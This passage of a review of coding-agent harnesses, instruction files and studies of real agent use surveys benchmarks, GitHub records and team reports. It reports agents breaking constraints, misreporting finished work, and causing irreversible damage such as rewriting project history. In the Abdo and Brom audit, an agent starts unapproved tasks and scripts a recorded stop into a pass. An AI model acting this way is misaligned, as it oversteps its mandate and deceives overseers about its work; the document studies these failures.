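At the smallest window, the trimming version's runs also took twice as many turns in total as the plain version's, and 4.6 hours instead of 1.3, because the plain version's runs kept ending early. Part of the gain could come from the other changes, such as telling the agent to try something different when it repeated a failing command. Lewis tested the changes only as a package, with one run per task, but the package also helped three other small models.

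Most operators would gain less, since few popular harnesses stop when the window fills. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of harnesses' source code, lists Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex and OpenCode among those that summarize automatically. Liu and Han's results also suggest that the gain is limited in larger windows. In a 131,000-token window, mini-SWE-agent ran out of room on 11 of the 45 hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, but the other harnesses solved only three of those 11.

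Fan and colleagues compared ways of trimming an agent's conversation, using four open models and context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Trimming helped most in the smallest windows, mainly by keeping runs from overflowing them. The most efficient method replaced old tool output with a short placeholder and asked the model for a summary only if the conversation was still too long. Letting the model retrieve the removed text made no difference to accuracy because the model rarely retrieved it.

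Smaller studies point the same way:

- In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), summarizing raised a 27B model's pass rate on long sessions by 12.3 points, but the gain disappeared under a tight time limit.
- *CliffCompaction* (2026) trims by fixed rules instead of asking a model for a summary. It halved the cost on a set of command-line tasks while solving more of them.
- *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested two models with windows of a million tokens. It made no meaningful difference whether the harness summarized at 160,000 tokens, at 380,000 or somewhere in between.

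The last result may not carry over to operators' real sessions. A benchmark agent gets its whole task at the start and creates nearly everything else in the conversation itself, so it can often recover a lost detail by rereading a file. In a real session, much of the conversation consists of the operator's instructions, which the agent can't recover that way if a summary drops them.

### A badly connected harness

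Some comparisons mostly measure how well the researchers attached each harness to the benchmark. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, with the same model and two different connections. With a minimal one, the model had to write its change as a patch, a text format that lists the lines to add and remove. The evaluator couldn't apply 69% of these patches, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break, and OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the tasks. With a full connection, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software worked out what had changed. OpenClaw then solved 71.2%. (An earlier version of the paper, which Liu and Han cite, gave 19.1% and 73.4%.)

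Neither the model nor its understanding of the bugs explains that 52-point gap. Smaller faults of the same kind are easier to miss. OpenCode downloads its search program the first time it needs it, which fails offline, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without it, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with one model on the hard tasks, a difference of only five tasks.

Zheng and colleagues compared seven harnesses, all properly connected, with three models on 350 tasks in eight programming languages, with three runs each. The widest gap was 24.3 points, between Hermes Agent and GenericAgent when both used Qwen 3.6-flash. Much of the spread comes from GenericAgent and an automatically modified version of it. Among the other five harnesses, the gaps were 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points, depending on the model. Hermes Agent came first with all three models, but led OpenClaw by only about 2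 points each time.

### Gains that reverse with another model

A harness can also do well with one model and badly with another, so testing it with only one model can mislead. With Qwen3.8-27B on Liu and Han's 447 easier tasks, OpenCode passed 70.1%, Claude Code 78.2% and mini-SWE-agent 79.3%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs.

The loss with Qwen seems to come from the limit on reply length. Qwen sometimes reasoned for so long that it hit the limit before doing anything. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. 34 OpenCode runs ended that way, and all but one failed. On the affected tasks, a higher limit raised the number of passing runs from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the explanation, though the difference isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.076). Adding Claude Code's message to OpenCode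 helped less, perhaps because the long replies didn't reliably recur.

Nobody has explained OpenCode's lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The lead may not hold generally even for that model, since the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the easier tasks.

### Updates that raise the bill

A harness can also change during use, since many update themselves or prompt users to update. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model. They ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks. The pass rate varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, while tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones.

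Token use didn't rise steadily. One of the releases that used the fewest tokens came partway through, and the next release, published a day later, used 52% more tokens for the same pass rate. That update rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. It passed all of the project's automatic checks, none of which measured token use.

Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a modest improvement, and the model was weaker than those most operators use. But Liu and Han found something similar with a strong model. Opus 5 passed 34 of the 45 hard tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code, within a task or two of its score in the current release, at 44% of the cost. The old release was cheaper mostly because it didn't turn on extended reasoning by default, so operators may be able to save some of that money by changing that setting.

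### Choosing a harness

These experiments give an operator with a strong model and a large context window little reason to switch harnesses in the hope of better fixes. Well-connected coding harnesses mostly differ by a few points, too little to notice in daily work, and changing the model changes more outcomes. It makes sense to choose a harness mainly on other grounds, such as whether it can enforce a check, how long it takes to finish, and how reliably the chosen model opens skills in it.

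Operators who run a small model on their own computer should choose a harness more carefully, because the context window is often small too. They should avoid a harness that stops when the conversation fills the window, and check how a harness handles replies that get cut off. A test with the model they plan to use is more useful than a ranking made with another one.

The provider's bill is a better guide to cost than the harness's token counter. Dividing the bill by the number of solved tasks accounts for the money spent on failures, which can be substantial. In the Qwen Code experiment, failed tasks used 2.7 times as many tokens as solved ones.

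The harness with the lowest cost per solved task isn't always the best choice, though. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GenericAgent solved about 250 of Zheng and colleagues' 350 tasks for $12, and Hermes Agent solved 286 for $36. The 36 extra solved tasks cost about 67 cents each, far less than most people's time is worth.

It also helps to record the harness version along with the model name. If an agent suddenly gets slower or more expensive, the cause may be a harness update rather than the model.

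## Records of real use

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and usually the guidance. People's own work with agents also leaves records. Public GitHub projects keep every saved version of their files and every proposed change, and some developers publish full logs of their sessions.

### How many projects have instruction files

Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, counted about 1.4 million AGENTS.md files on GitHub in November 2026, up from about 20,000 in August 2025. The earlier number comes from archived copies of the format's website, which publishes the result of the same search. The site's current figure, "over 60k", has not changed since January 2026 and is far out of date. The search counts files rather than projects, and about half of the 1.4 million are in subfolders. In total, 719,000 projects have an AGENTS.md in the top folder,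 and slightly more have a CLAUDE.md there.

Many of those projects are small or personal. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covers only the 22,854 active projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). In October 2026, 26.3% of them had one of the two files in the top folder. Among the 89 projects with the most stars, the share was 59.6%. Projects about language models or agents made up 27.9% of those with a file, but only 13.3% of comparable projects without one.

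At the end of September 2026, OpenAI deleted the main AGENTS.md from the public Codex project, along with its other guidance for agents. Sharma doesn't explain why.

### What the files contain

Zarzycki used Claude models to split the files into 341,852 statements and label each one. The median project has 818 words of instructions. On average, 53% of a project's statements are rules, 30% describe the project, and 18% are references such as commands and pointers to other documents. About three quarters of projects have a rule about code conventions, and nearly as many have one about building the software. About half include an instruction for the agent to check its work before declaring it done.

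Vague instructions, presumably including "Write clean code", appear in 40.5% of projects but make up only 3.5% of all instructions. Nearly three quarters of instructions give no reason. That may not matter much, since giving one didn't reliably help in the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues.

The figures for subject areas are rough. Zarzycki checked 60 statements by hand and agreed with the models' choice of subject area for only 43% to 50% of them, but agreed on whether a statement was a rule or a description for 82% to 83%.

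A third of the projects' instructions show some trace of a generator, shared text or an AI agent. In 15.8%, the wording or headings match the output of a harness's built-in command for creating such files. Some tools also add text to the files. The web framework Next.js, for example, adds a warning that its current version may differ from what the model learned in training. Zarzycki points out that this makes it harder to distinguish machine-written from developer-written files, the two kinds that Gloaguen and colleagues compared.

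Projects with several instruction files can also give agents conflicting guidance. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections from such projects and found different guidance in 16.1%. In Dawarich, a location-tracking app, AGENTS.md specifies the code formatter Prettier, while CLAUDE.md specifies Biome, so agents following different files could keep reformatting each other's work.

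Most of the popular projects avoid this problem by having one file point to the other. Of the 2,388 projects in Zarzycki's census that have both files, only 598 keep separate content in each. Claude Code added support for AGENTS.md in September 2026, which may make the second file unnecessary.

Estimates of how often people update these files vary widely. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of projects had edited their instructions after creating them, while Shanto and colleagues found that 40.4% of files had only one recorded modification. Xu and Wu cite a third figure, 73.8% never changed, from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). That study covered private company projects and included other kinds of configuration, such as saved commands, so its figure is hard to compare with the other two. Even an edited file can be out of date, as the stale lines in Mehtiyev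 and colleagues' experiment showed.

### Plans and specifications

Saved plans for single tasks are much rarer. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 projects for plans saved in the folders associated with Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, and found 85 plans in ten projects, 66 of them in one project. The plans mostly list steps, files to change and tests to run, and 78 of the 85 were saved once and never revised. Other plans may be stored elsewhere or stay on developers' own machines, so these counts are weak evidence of how often people plan.

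Specifications are much more common. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public projects. Nearly all date from 2025 or later. The number of projects overstates how many people use specifications, because one account that generates apps automatically owns 13,749 of them.

Agarwal and colleagues then examined 266 active projects. The two most widely used tools in these projects, OpenSpec and Spec Kit, instruct users to describe what the software should do and keep technical details in other documents. A language model classified 77.6% of a set of 1,000 specification files as including such details anyway. The details may help an agent with a difficult task, but they also make the specification more likely to become outdated. About four fifths of the files had been saved only once,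 partly because OpenSpec creates a new file for every change.

### How people work with agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the best public record of whole sessions. Its data comes from developers who had installed Entire.io, a tool that publishes an agent's session log with the resulting code and records which lines the agent wrote. The dataset has grown from about 6,000 sessions in the first version to almost 18,000 in the current one, from more than 700 projects. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

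In these sessions, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the saved project. People deleted or left out about 30%, and the agents overwrote most of the remaining 10% or so. In the first version of the dataset, 44% survived. The two figures come from different sets of sessions, so the rise doesn't show that agents improved.

Code survival is also a poor measure of quality. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code, a style called vibe coding. More of the agent's code survived in these sessions (65.0%), but an automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as in code people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues suggest people may keep more of the code because they check it less. Vibe coding also cost the most, at a median of $2.71 per 100 saved lines, compared with $0.92 when the person and the agent both wrote code.

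A language model also sorted the sessions by how the user behaved:

- *Expert nitpickers* keep the same goal and correct the details of the agent's work.
- *Vague requesters* leave much of the task unstated and let the agent decide.
- *Mind changers* switch goals partway through.

Expert nitpickers were the most common type of user, even in vibe coding. Users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns. But a model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, so a correction usually doesn't mean the session failed. Most benchmarks don't include this kind of user feedback.

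Developers had to opt in to the logging, so the dataset leans towards early adopters who are comfortable working in public. Someone who can't read code would have trouble nitpicking the way these developers do.

### What people complain about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a user objected to what an agent had done. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories, mostly from agents built into code editors. A language model picked out possible disagreements, and a second pass removed nearly half because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

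The table shows what the agents had done. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to more than one category.

| Problem | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the user wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Called a feature finished when it still failed |
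| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke the project's tests |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed stored temporary files for a fault in one particular file |
| Did more than the user asked | 10.2% | Changed the code in response to a question |
| Ran a command wrongly | 2.9% | Used the wrong path |

The 38.3% is a share of complaints. The rate at which agents break rules can't be calculated from these logs, because a rule that the agent follows produces no complaint. The checks by Voria and colleagues come closer to measuring that rate. The share of complaints was 49.5% in command-line sessions and 32.3% in code editors, but Tang and colleagues warn that the two groups used different agents for different work.

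Requests caused some of the trouble. In 44.1% of the episodes where the agent misread the user, the request had left out something important.

The conversation showed a fix in only 9.3% of these episodes (1,504). In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the user objected. The user took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The 3.0% doesn't measure how often agents correct themselves overall, because an agent that caught its own mistake before the user said anything would usually not be in the data. A user who quietly fixed the code wouldn't be either.

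In most of the episodes, the user lost only time and trust. In 11 of them, the agent did damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share. False reports are probably more worrying than broken constraints for an operator who relies on the agent's final message.

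### Why acceptance is a poor measure

Agents propose changes to GitHub projects as pull requests, which a maintainer can merge (accept) or close. Merge rates are easy to collect, so many studies use them to measure quality. For example, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests by Claude were more likely to be merged than those by Copilot, Cursor or Devin.

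Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 717 of 11,048 closed pull requests by agents. Of the 353 rejected ones, 35.7% contained a clear failure by the agent, such as code that failed its tests. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons unrelated to the code's quality, such as duplication or long inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Of the 364 merged ones, 15.4% needed a reviewer's comments or edits first.

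These differences are large enough to change how agents compare. In the wider dataset, maintainers rejected 29.0% of Codex's pull requests and 46.4% of Devin's, which makes Codex look much better. But clear failures explained 47.8% of Codex's rejections and only 24.2% of Devin's:

Codex: 29.0% × 47.8% ≈ 14% of pull requests rejected for a clear failure

Devin: 46.4% × 24.2% ≈ 11% of pull requests rejected for a clear failure

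So the 17-point gap disappears. This is a rough calculation from small samples, and the rejections without a visible reason could shift the result in either direction, but it shows that merge rate alone isn't enough to rank the two agents.

A merge doesn't always mean that someone reviewed the code. In the data analysed in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026), 57.7% of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes. In a subset of these projects, owners or members had started at least 43.8% of the agents' pull requests, so the person who accepted a change may often have been the one who asked for it.

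Russo mainly asked how much the outcome depends on the project. Across 392 projects, differences between projects accounted for about two fifths of the variation in the time to merge or close agents' pull requests, even after Russo adjusted for the size of the change, the agent, and the project's popularity and age. In 280 projects with enough pull requests from both agents and people, the variation between projects was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people.

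An agent's overall merge rate depends partly on which projects people use it in. This doesn't mean that the project matters more than the agent. The data can't fully separate their effects, because in 285 of the 392 projects all the pull requests came from a single agent.

Instruction files explained almost none of the differences between projects. About half of the projects had one, but accounting for this changed the variation between projects by less than 2.5% on every measure. The pull requests date from July 2025 or earlier, when agents and instruction files were less developed.

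### Before and after an instruction file

*Toward Instructions-as-Code* (Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) compares 148 projects before and after each added an instruction file, using 15,549 pull requests by agents. The merge rate rose by at least 20% in 41 projects and fell by at least 20% in 39. Counting smaller changes as well, it rose in 65 projects, fell in 76 and stayed the same in seven.

These are changes relative to the starting rate, and some projects had as few as five pull requests before the file and five after. If maintainers merged three of the first five and four of the second five, that one extra merge would count as a 33% rise. Chance alone would produce many large rises and falls. There is no sign in these results that adding a file usually helps, but a modest benefit or harm could easily go undetected.

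Files had a median length of 976 words in projects where the merge rate rose by at least 20%, and 569 words in projects where it fell by at least 20%. Arabat and Sayagh recommend more detailed files for this reason. However, a team that writes a long file may also put more effort into its requests and reviews, and in McMillan's experiment, a longer file didn't make the agent follow its rule more often.

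Other things also change around the time a project adds an instruction file. The team may switch to a newer model, get better at writing requests or start giving agents harder jobs. In one project, Boxtribute, the median time to merge an agent's change fell from 71.5 hours to 22.4 after the project added its file. The file was the product of a long discussion between a developer and Copilot, and the developer may have learned as much from the discussion as the agent gained from the file.

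Denisov-Blanch and colleagues allowed for some of this by comparing how projects changed after adopting agents with how other projects changed over the same period. They separated adopters that had shared configuration for AI tools, such as an instruction file, from those that had none. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, code complexity rose 53% without such configuration and 27% with it. Automatic warnings about the code also rose 1.7 times as much without it. The number of saved changes rose by 28% to 38% either way.

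That large gap is consistent with instruction files helping to keep code simple. But, as is usual with such records, the method can't rule out that careful teams both write the files and keep their code simpler for other reasons. Zarzycki also found that popular projects are more likely to have instruction files, as did Shanto and colleagues. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say that engineering discipline or better models may explain part of the gap, and they treat the result as a hypothesis to test. A fair test would require assigning instruction files to projects at random.

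### What practitioners report

Interviews can help explain why people choose a practice, which is seldom clear from files and logs. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 people who write specifications for agents, eight of whom had built and released a tool for doing so, and analysed discussions on Reddit.

Almost none of the people interviewed used a published tool without changing it. They added their own steps or their company's standards, or built a tool themselves. Most who explained when they write a specification said they do so only for large or complex jobs and fix small bugs with a direct request. They also adjusted the amount of detail to what they thought the agent could manage. One team describes how to build something only where it expects the agent to do badly.

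Most people who hadn't built a tool read only part of the specifications or had another agent review them. Nearly everyone relied on agent-written tests to check the code, and only some also read the code.

Most participants said that specifications made agents more reliable but required more planning and reviewing. They couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same months, and one attributed the gains largely to better models. On Reddit, one team that had used specifications for months wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." People who had tried specifications and abandoned them were also less likely to be in the sample, because participants needed experience with specifications and many invitations went to people active in related discussions or projects.

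Self-reports are good evidence of what people do and which drawbacks they notice, but people's sense that an agent has improved may not match measured gains. Self-reports are more convincing when participants describe a benefit to their own thinking. Some noticed decisions they hadn't made yet when they read the agent's draft of a specification.

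## Reports from teams that build with agents

A few teams have published accounts of how they work, including what they tried and dropped, in much more detail than the sentence or two interviews usually give. The most detailed from 2026 come from OpenAI, Anthropic, and two researchers at the Federal Institute of Brasília who audited their own workflow. All the writers helped build the scaffolding they describe, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents.

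### A million lines without hand-written code

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a product that a team at OpenAI built without writing any code by hand. The team started with an empty project in late August 2025, and Codex wrote everything, including the tests, the documentation and the first AGENTS.md. Five months later the project had about a million lines of code, about 1,500 merged pull requests and hundreds of users inside OpenAI. The team had grown from three engineers to seven. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built a hand-written version for comparison.

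Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. When it failed at something, the engineers worked out what was missing and had Codex build it. For example, they set up the application so that Codex could start a separate copy for each change, open it in a browser and search its logs. Codex could then reproduce a bug and check its own fix. Some runs lasted more than six hours while the engineers slept.

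The team also began with one large AGENTS.md, which failed for four reasons. It left less room in the context for the task and the code, so Codex missed important constraints or pursued the wrong ones. With so many instructions marked as important, none stood out. Outdated rules piled up, and Codex couldn't tell which ones still held. Finally, a program can't easily check one long document for gaps or outdated rules.

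The complaint about outdated rules has the strongest experimental support, since Xu and Wu's agents usually followed stale instructions. The complaint about length is harder to judge. Length made no difference in McMillan's experiment, but that test scored only one rule. Lopopolo doesn't give the length of the file that failed or count how often Codex broke its rules.

The replacement is an AGENTS.md of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a `docs` folder. The folder holds design decisions, product specifications, current and finished plans, known weaknesses in the code, and reference material on outside tools. The engineers also record decisions from chats and meetings there, because Codex has no access to those conversations. Programs check that the documents are current and correctly linked, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and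 proposes corrections.

This arrangement works only if Codex opens the right document at the right time, and Lopopolo doesn't report how often it does. In an experiment by Han, Xu and colleagues, agents using some models opened the right skill only about a third of the time. Khatri's comparison of a full AGENTS.md with separate topic pages is the closest test of the change itself, but it was too small to rule out a useful gain. The shorter file may still be easier to maintain, which Khatri didn't measure.

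### Error messages that explain the fix

Documentation alone did not keep the code consistent, so the team turned rules that Codex kept breaking into automatic checks. One rule divides each area of the product into layers, from data types to the user interface, and lets code depend on other layers in only one direction. Linters that Codex wrote report any violation. Other checks cover names, file sizes and the format of log messages.

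The engineers write the linters' error messages so that they include instructions for the repair. In the login project, where `src/api` holds the server code and `src/lib` the shared helpers, such a message might look like this:

```
src/lib/dates.js uses code from src/api/bookings.js.
Shared helpers must not depend on server code.
Move the function you need into src/lib, then run this check again.
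```

The message enters the context only when the agent breaks the rule, which is when the agent can act on it. This could avoid the problem McMillan found, where the agent followed a rule less often as it wrote more code. The message reaches the model as tool output, which Xu and Wu suspect models treat as less binding than an instruction. That may matter little here, because the check keeps failing until the code complies.

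The team limits what it enforces. For instance, it requires Codex to check the form of any data that enters the program but doesn't specify how. Codex seems to favor the Zod library, which nobody told it to use.

Codex also copies whatever patterns it finds in a project, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up its code. They then wrote down principles for the code and scheduled agents to look for violations and propose small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Regular cleanup deals with the gradual decline in code quality that prompts mostly failed to slow in SlopCodeBench.

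The project is strong evidence that agents can write a working product of this size, but it doesn't show which part of the scaffolding made the difference, because the team never tried leaving any part out. The engineers also know Codex better than most operators do, and they had unusual freedom to make mistakes. Human review is optional, and few checks can block a change, because the team finds that correcting errors later takes less effort. Lopopolo calls this irresponsible for teams that produce fewer changes, warns against expecting the same results without a similar investment, and doesn't know how well the structure of such a project will hold up over years.

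### One agent against a planner, a builder and an evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published a report on building whole applications from a request of a sentence or two. It is the work of Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at the company, whom InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* quotes. Rajasekaran's harness has three agents:

- The planner expands the request into a product specification. It leaves out technical detail, because a mistake there would spread to everything built on it.
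- The builder writes the application one feature at a time.
- The evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it.

Before work on each feature starts, the builder and the evaluator agree in writing on what counts as finished. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the builder gets the evaluator's notes and tries again.

Rajasekaran used the same one-sentence prompt to ask a single agent and the full harness for a tool for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The times and costs come from BestHub's *From Code Writing to Continuous Development*, a summary of Rajasekaran's report.

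| | One agent | Planner, builder and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Scope | The editors and play mode in the request | 16 features, including sound, animation and sharing |
| Playing a game | Characters appeared but didn't respond to the controls | Playable, with faulty physics and a wall too high to jump |

The full harness clearly produced the better tool, but this comparison can't show that three agents were the best way to spend $200. Rajasekaran ran each setup once and judged the results personally. The same money would have paid for 22 attempts by the single agent. An operator could also have told that agent the controls didn't work and let it continue, but Rajasekaran doesn't report trying this.

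### Why a separate agent does the grading

Rajasekaran added an evaluator because agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person would call it mediocre. The problem is worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good.

A separate evaluator is also a language model and also too lenient. In early runs, Claude found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It tested the obvious features and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran searched the evaluator's logs for verdicts that a person would have disagreed with and rewrote its instructions to correct them. This took several rounds but was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

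The tuned evaluator reported faults that the builder could act on. In *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, ericfode gives examples, including a rectangle-fill tool that placed tiles only at the start and end of a mouse drag. The evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took several steps to reach.

Other evidence for a separate reviewer is mixed. Mohsin and colleagues found self-checking weak, but Srinivasan and colleagues found that review by another agent did not reliably make the teams in their experiment safer. Rajasekaran's evaluator had two advantages over an ordinary reviewer, since it used the finished application and had explicit pass marks.

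A smaller experiment with web page designs suggests that written criteria help even before an evaluator applies them. Rajasekaran gave the builder and the evaluator the same four criteria, covering overall design, originality, craft and usability. The builder's first attempt was already noticeably better than one made without guidance. Later rounds usually improved the design, but Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, so operators should keep every version.

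### Removing parts for a newer model

Rajasekaran argues that every part of a harness rests on an assumption that the model can't do something alone. That assumption may be wrong from the start or become wrong when a better model comes out. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it thought its context window was nearly full, so an earlier Anthropic harness cleared the window and started a new agent with written notes from the old one. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so Rajasekaran dropped the restarts.

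Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the three-agent harness by cutting many parts at once. The results got worse, and Rajasekaran couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time and looked at the effect.

With Opus 4.6, the builder stayed on course for more than two hours without having to work feature by feature. The evaluator did not need to run until the builder had finished the whole application. The team kept the planner because without it the builder started coding at once and produced an application with fewer features.

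The simplified harness built a music production program that runs in a browser, which took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70, according to BestHub. The evaluator found that several central features appeared in the interface but didn't work. For instance, users couldn't drag a clip along the timeline, and the record button didn't record. So the evaluator was still useful on a job near the limit of what the model could do. Rajasekaran found that it had become an unnecessary expense on easier jobs.

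The lower cost doesn't show that the simpler harness was more efficient, because the application and the model had both changed. Rajasekaran also relied on personal judgement of a few long runs, and runs with the same setup can differ a lot. Still, removing one part at a time is a better method than adding parts until something works, and it needs no special equipment.

### Auditing a workflow with approval at every stage

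In Rajasekaran's harness, a separate agent did the grading, but in many homemade workflows the main agent both runs the checks and decides whether they apply. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) searched the logs of one such workflow, which they had designed for Claude Code, to see how often its rules were followed. Nearly all the logged work with surviving model records ran on Claude Opus 5.

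The user approves four documents in turn: a record of the main decision, a specification, a plan and a task list. Before each approval, a read-only reviewer agent checks the document against a fixed list of defects. The main agent then gives each task to a new agent, with a list of the files it may change. After each group of tasks, the main agent compares the project folder with an earlier inventory and should stop work if a file has changed that no task listed.

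The logs cover nine features in seven projects from September and October 2026. Only four of the features were software. The others were two books, two stages of work on a research article, and the paper itself. By the end, five of the nine features were finished and 288 of the 581 planned tasks were done.

The reviewer's reports survive from only four projects, none of them software, so they are indirect evidence about reviewing plans for code. In 15 of the 20 documents, the first review found at least one problem serious enough to block progress. The most common were unproven technical claims, subjective acceptance criteria, and checks that nobody could run as written. The table covers the four documents that need approval.

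| Document | Reviews | Blocking problems | Tokens used by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record | 8 | 8 | 0.19 million |
| Specification | 37 | 35 | 2.17 million |
| Plan | 32 | 11 | 4.69 million |
| Task list | 27 | 18 | 4.09 million |

Reviews of specifications found about 16 blocking problems per million tokens, compared with about two for plans. That is a reason to review early documents first, but more than half of the reviews come from one book project. Nobody checked whether the problems were real, and the reviewer may report too many. Only five of 111 reviews reported no defects, although the reviewer's instructions describe finding none as the normal result.

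The average review used about 110,000 tokens. The workflow calls for one review per document, but the main agent often ordered more. In the three projects with session transcripts, repeat reviews used three quarters of the reviewer's tokens. Thirty of the repeat reviews came after a report that had found no blocking problems. Six of those 30 found one, but the main agent had edited the documents in between and may have introduced some of the problems itself.

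The reviewer could raise a problem but not make anyone act on it. In one of the book projects, the main agent asked whether to replace a chapter's figures, misread the authors' vague reply as a yes, and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer pointed out that nobody had approved them, but the main agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking. The authors later had it undo the work.

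The main agent was just as lenient with the file checks. It ran 247 of them, flagged 11 and stopped work after four. Three of those stops were for changes by a program that copies files to cloud storage, and only one was for something a coding agent did. In another case, the main agent recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry remained. Abdo and Brom also found unlisted changes that the main agent had recorded as clean.

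Abdo and Brom suggest that a program should run the checks and enforce the stops, but they haven't tested this. They cite a supporting study by Dhruv and colleagues, in which some agents exceeded a round limit set only in the prompt. One ran for 67 rounds instead of 30.

The agents that carried out the tasks behaved better and left only one unlisted change in the project folder. There was no comparison, so this result can't be attributed to the list of permitted files. A pilot by Qu and colleagues, which Abdo and Brom also cite, makes it plausible that the list helped. In that pilot, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 never acted outside the request when the prompt spelled out what was authorised and what was off limits, but it did so in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that passage.

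The authors designed the workflow, were its only users, and had Claude Code analyse logs it had written. They still published failures that a company selling the workflow would have had little reason to report.

### How the companies' advice compares with the experiments

Most operators will get their guidance from the companies' help pages rather than from reports like these. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers its models up to Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* covers that company's newest ones. Microsoft (2026) published similar advice on instruction files in August. Some of the advice fits the experiments and some does not:

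| Advice | What experiments found |
|---|---|
| Keep an instruction file under 200 lines, because agents follow longer ones less well (Anthropic) | McMillan's agent followed a rule about equally often in files of 25 to 500 lines |
| Explain the reason for an instruction (Anthropic) | A reason made no difference to Opus 5 and lowered Sonnet 5's compliance by 22 points, according to Tsuchida and colleagues |
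| Tell the model what to do rather than what not to do (Anthropic) | Sonnet 5 followed a direct instruction four times as often as a ban with a double negative, in the same experiment |
| Describe the project's conventions (OpenAI) | Xu and Wu's agents followed written conventions in nine choices out of ten, even outdated ones |
| Add tests only when someone asks for them, the project requires them or existing tests would miss a fault (OpenAI) | Gloaguen and colleagues cut costs by removing the testing section from machine-written files, with no significant change in the pass rate |
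| Leave out general advice such as "Follow best practices" (Microsoft) | No direct test |

The companies probably based some of this advice on private tests, and their models change quickly, so a mismatch doesn't prove the advice wrong. Anthropic warns that a technique described for one model needs testing before use on another.

Anthropic's pages give some conflicting advice about CLAUDE.md. Its documentation for Claude Code lists the project's layout among the things to include. Its July advice, in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), is to leave out whatever Claude can see from the files and use most of the space for the project's pitfalls. The experiments support the July advice for strong models, which found the right files about as quickly without an overview.

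Anthropic also has a command that writes a first CLAUDE.md. Its playbook for teams recommends cutting that draft down to what a new colleague would need on the first day. Gloaguen and colleagues tested machine-written files whole or with one section removed, but they did not test files cut down that far.

Mehtiyev and colleagues suggested that a harness could warn about paths that no longer exist. Claude Code now has a command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, that looks for such paths, along with contradictions and instructions meant for older models. It proposes edits and makes them only if the operator agrees. Anthropic gives no figures for how many stale lines it finds.

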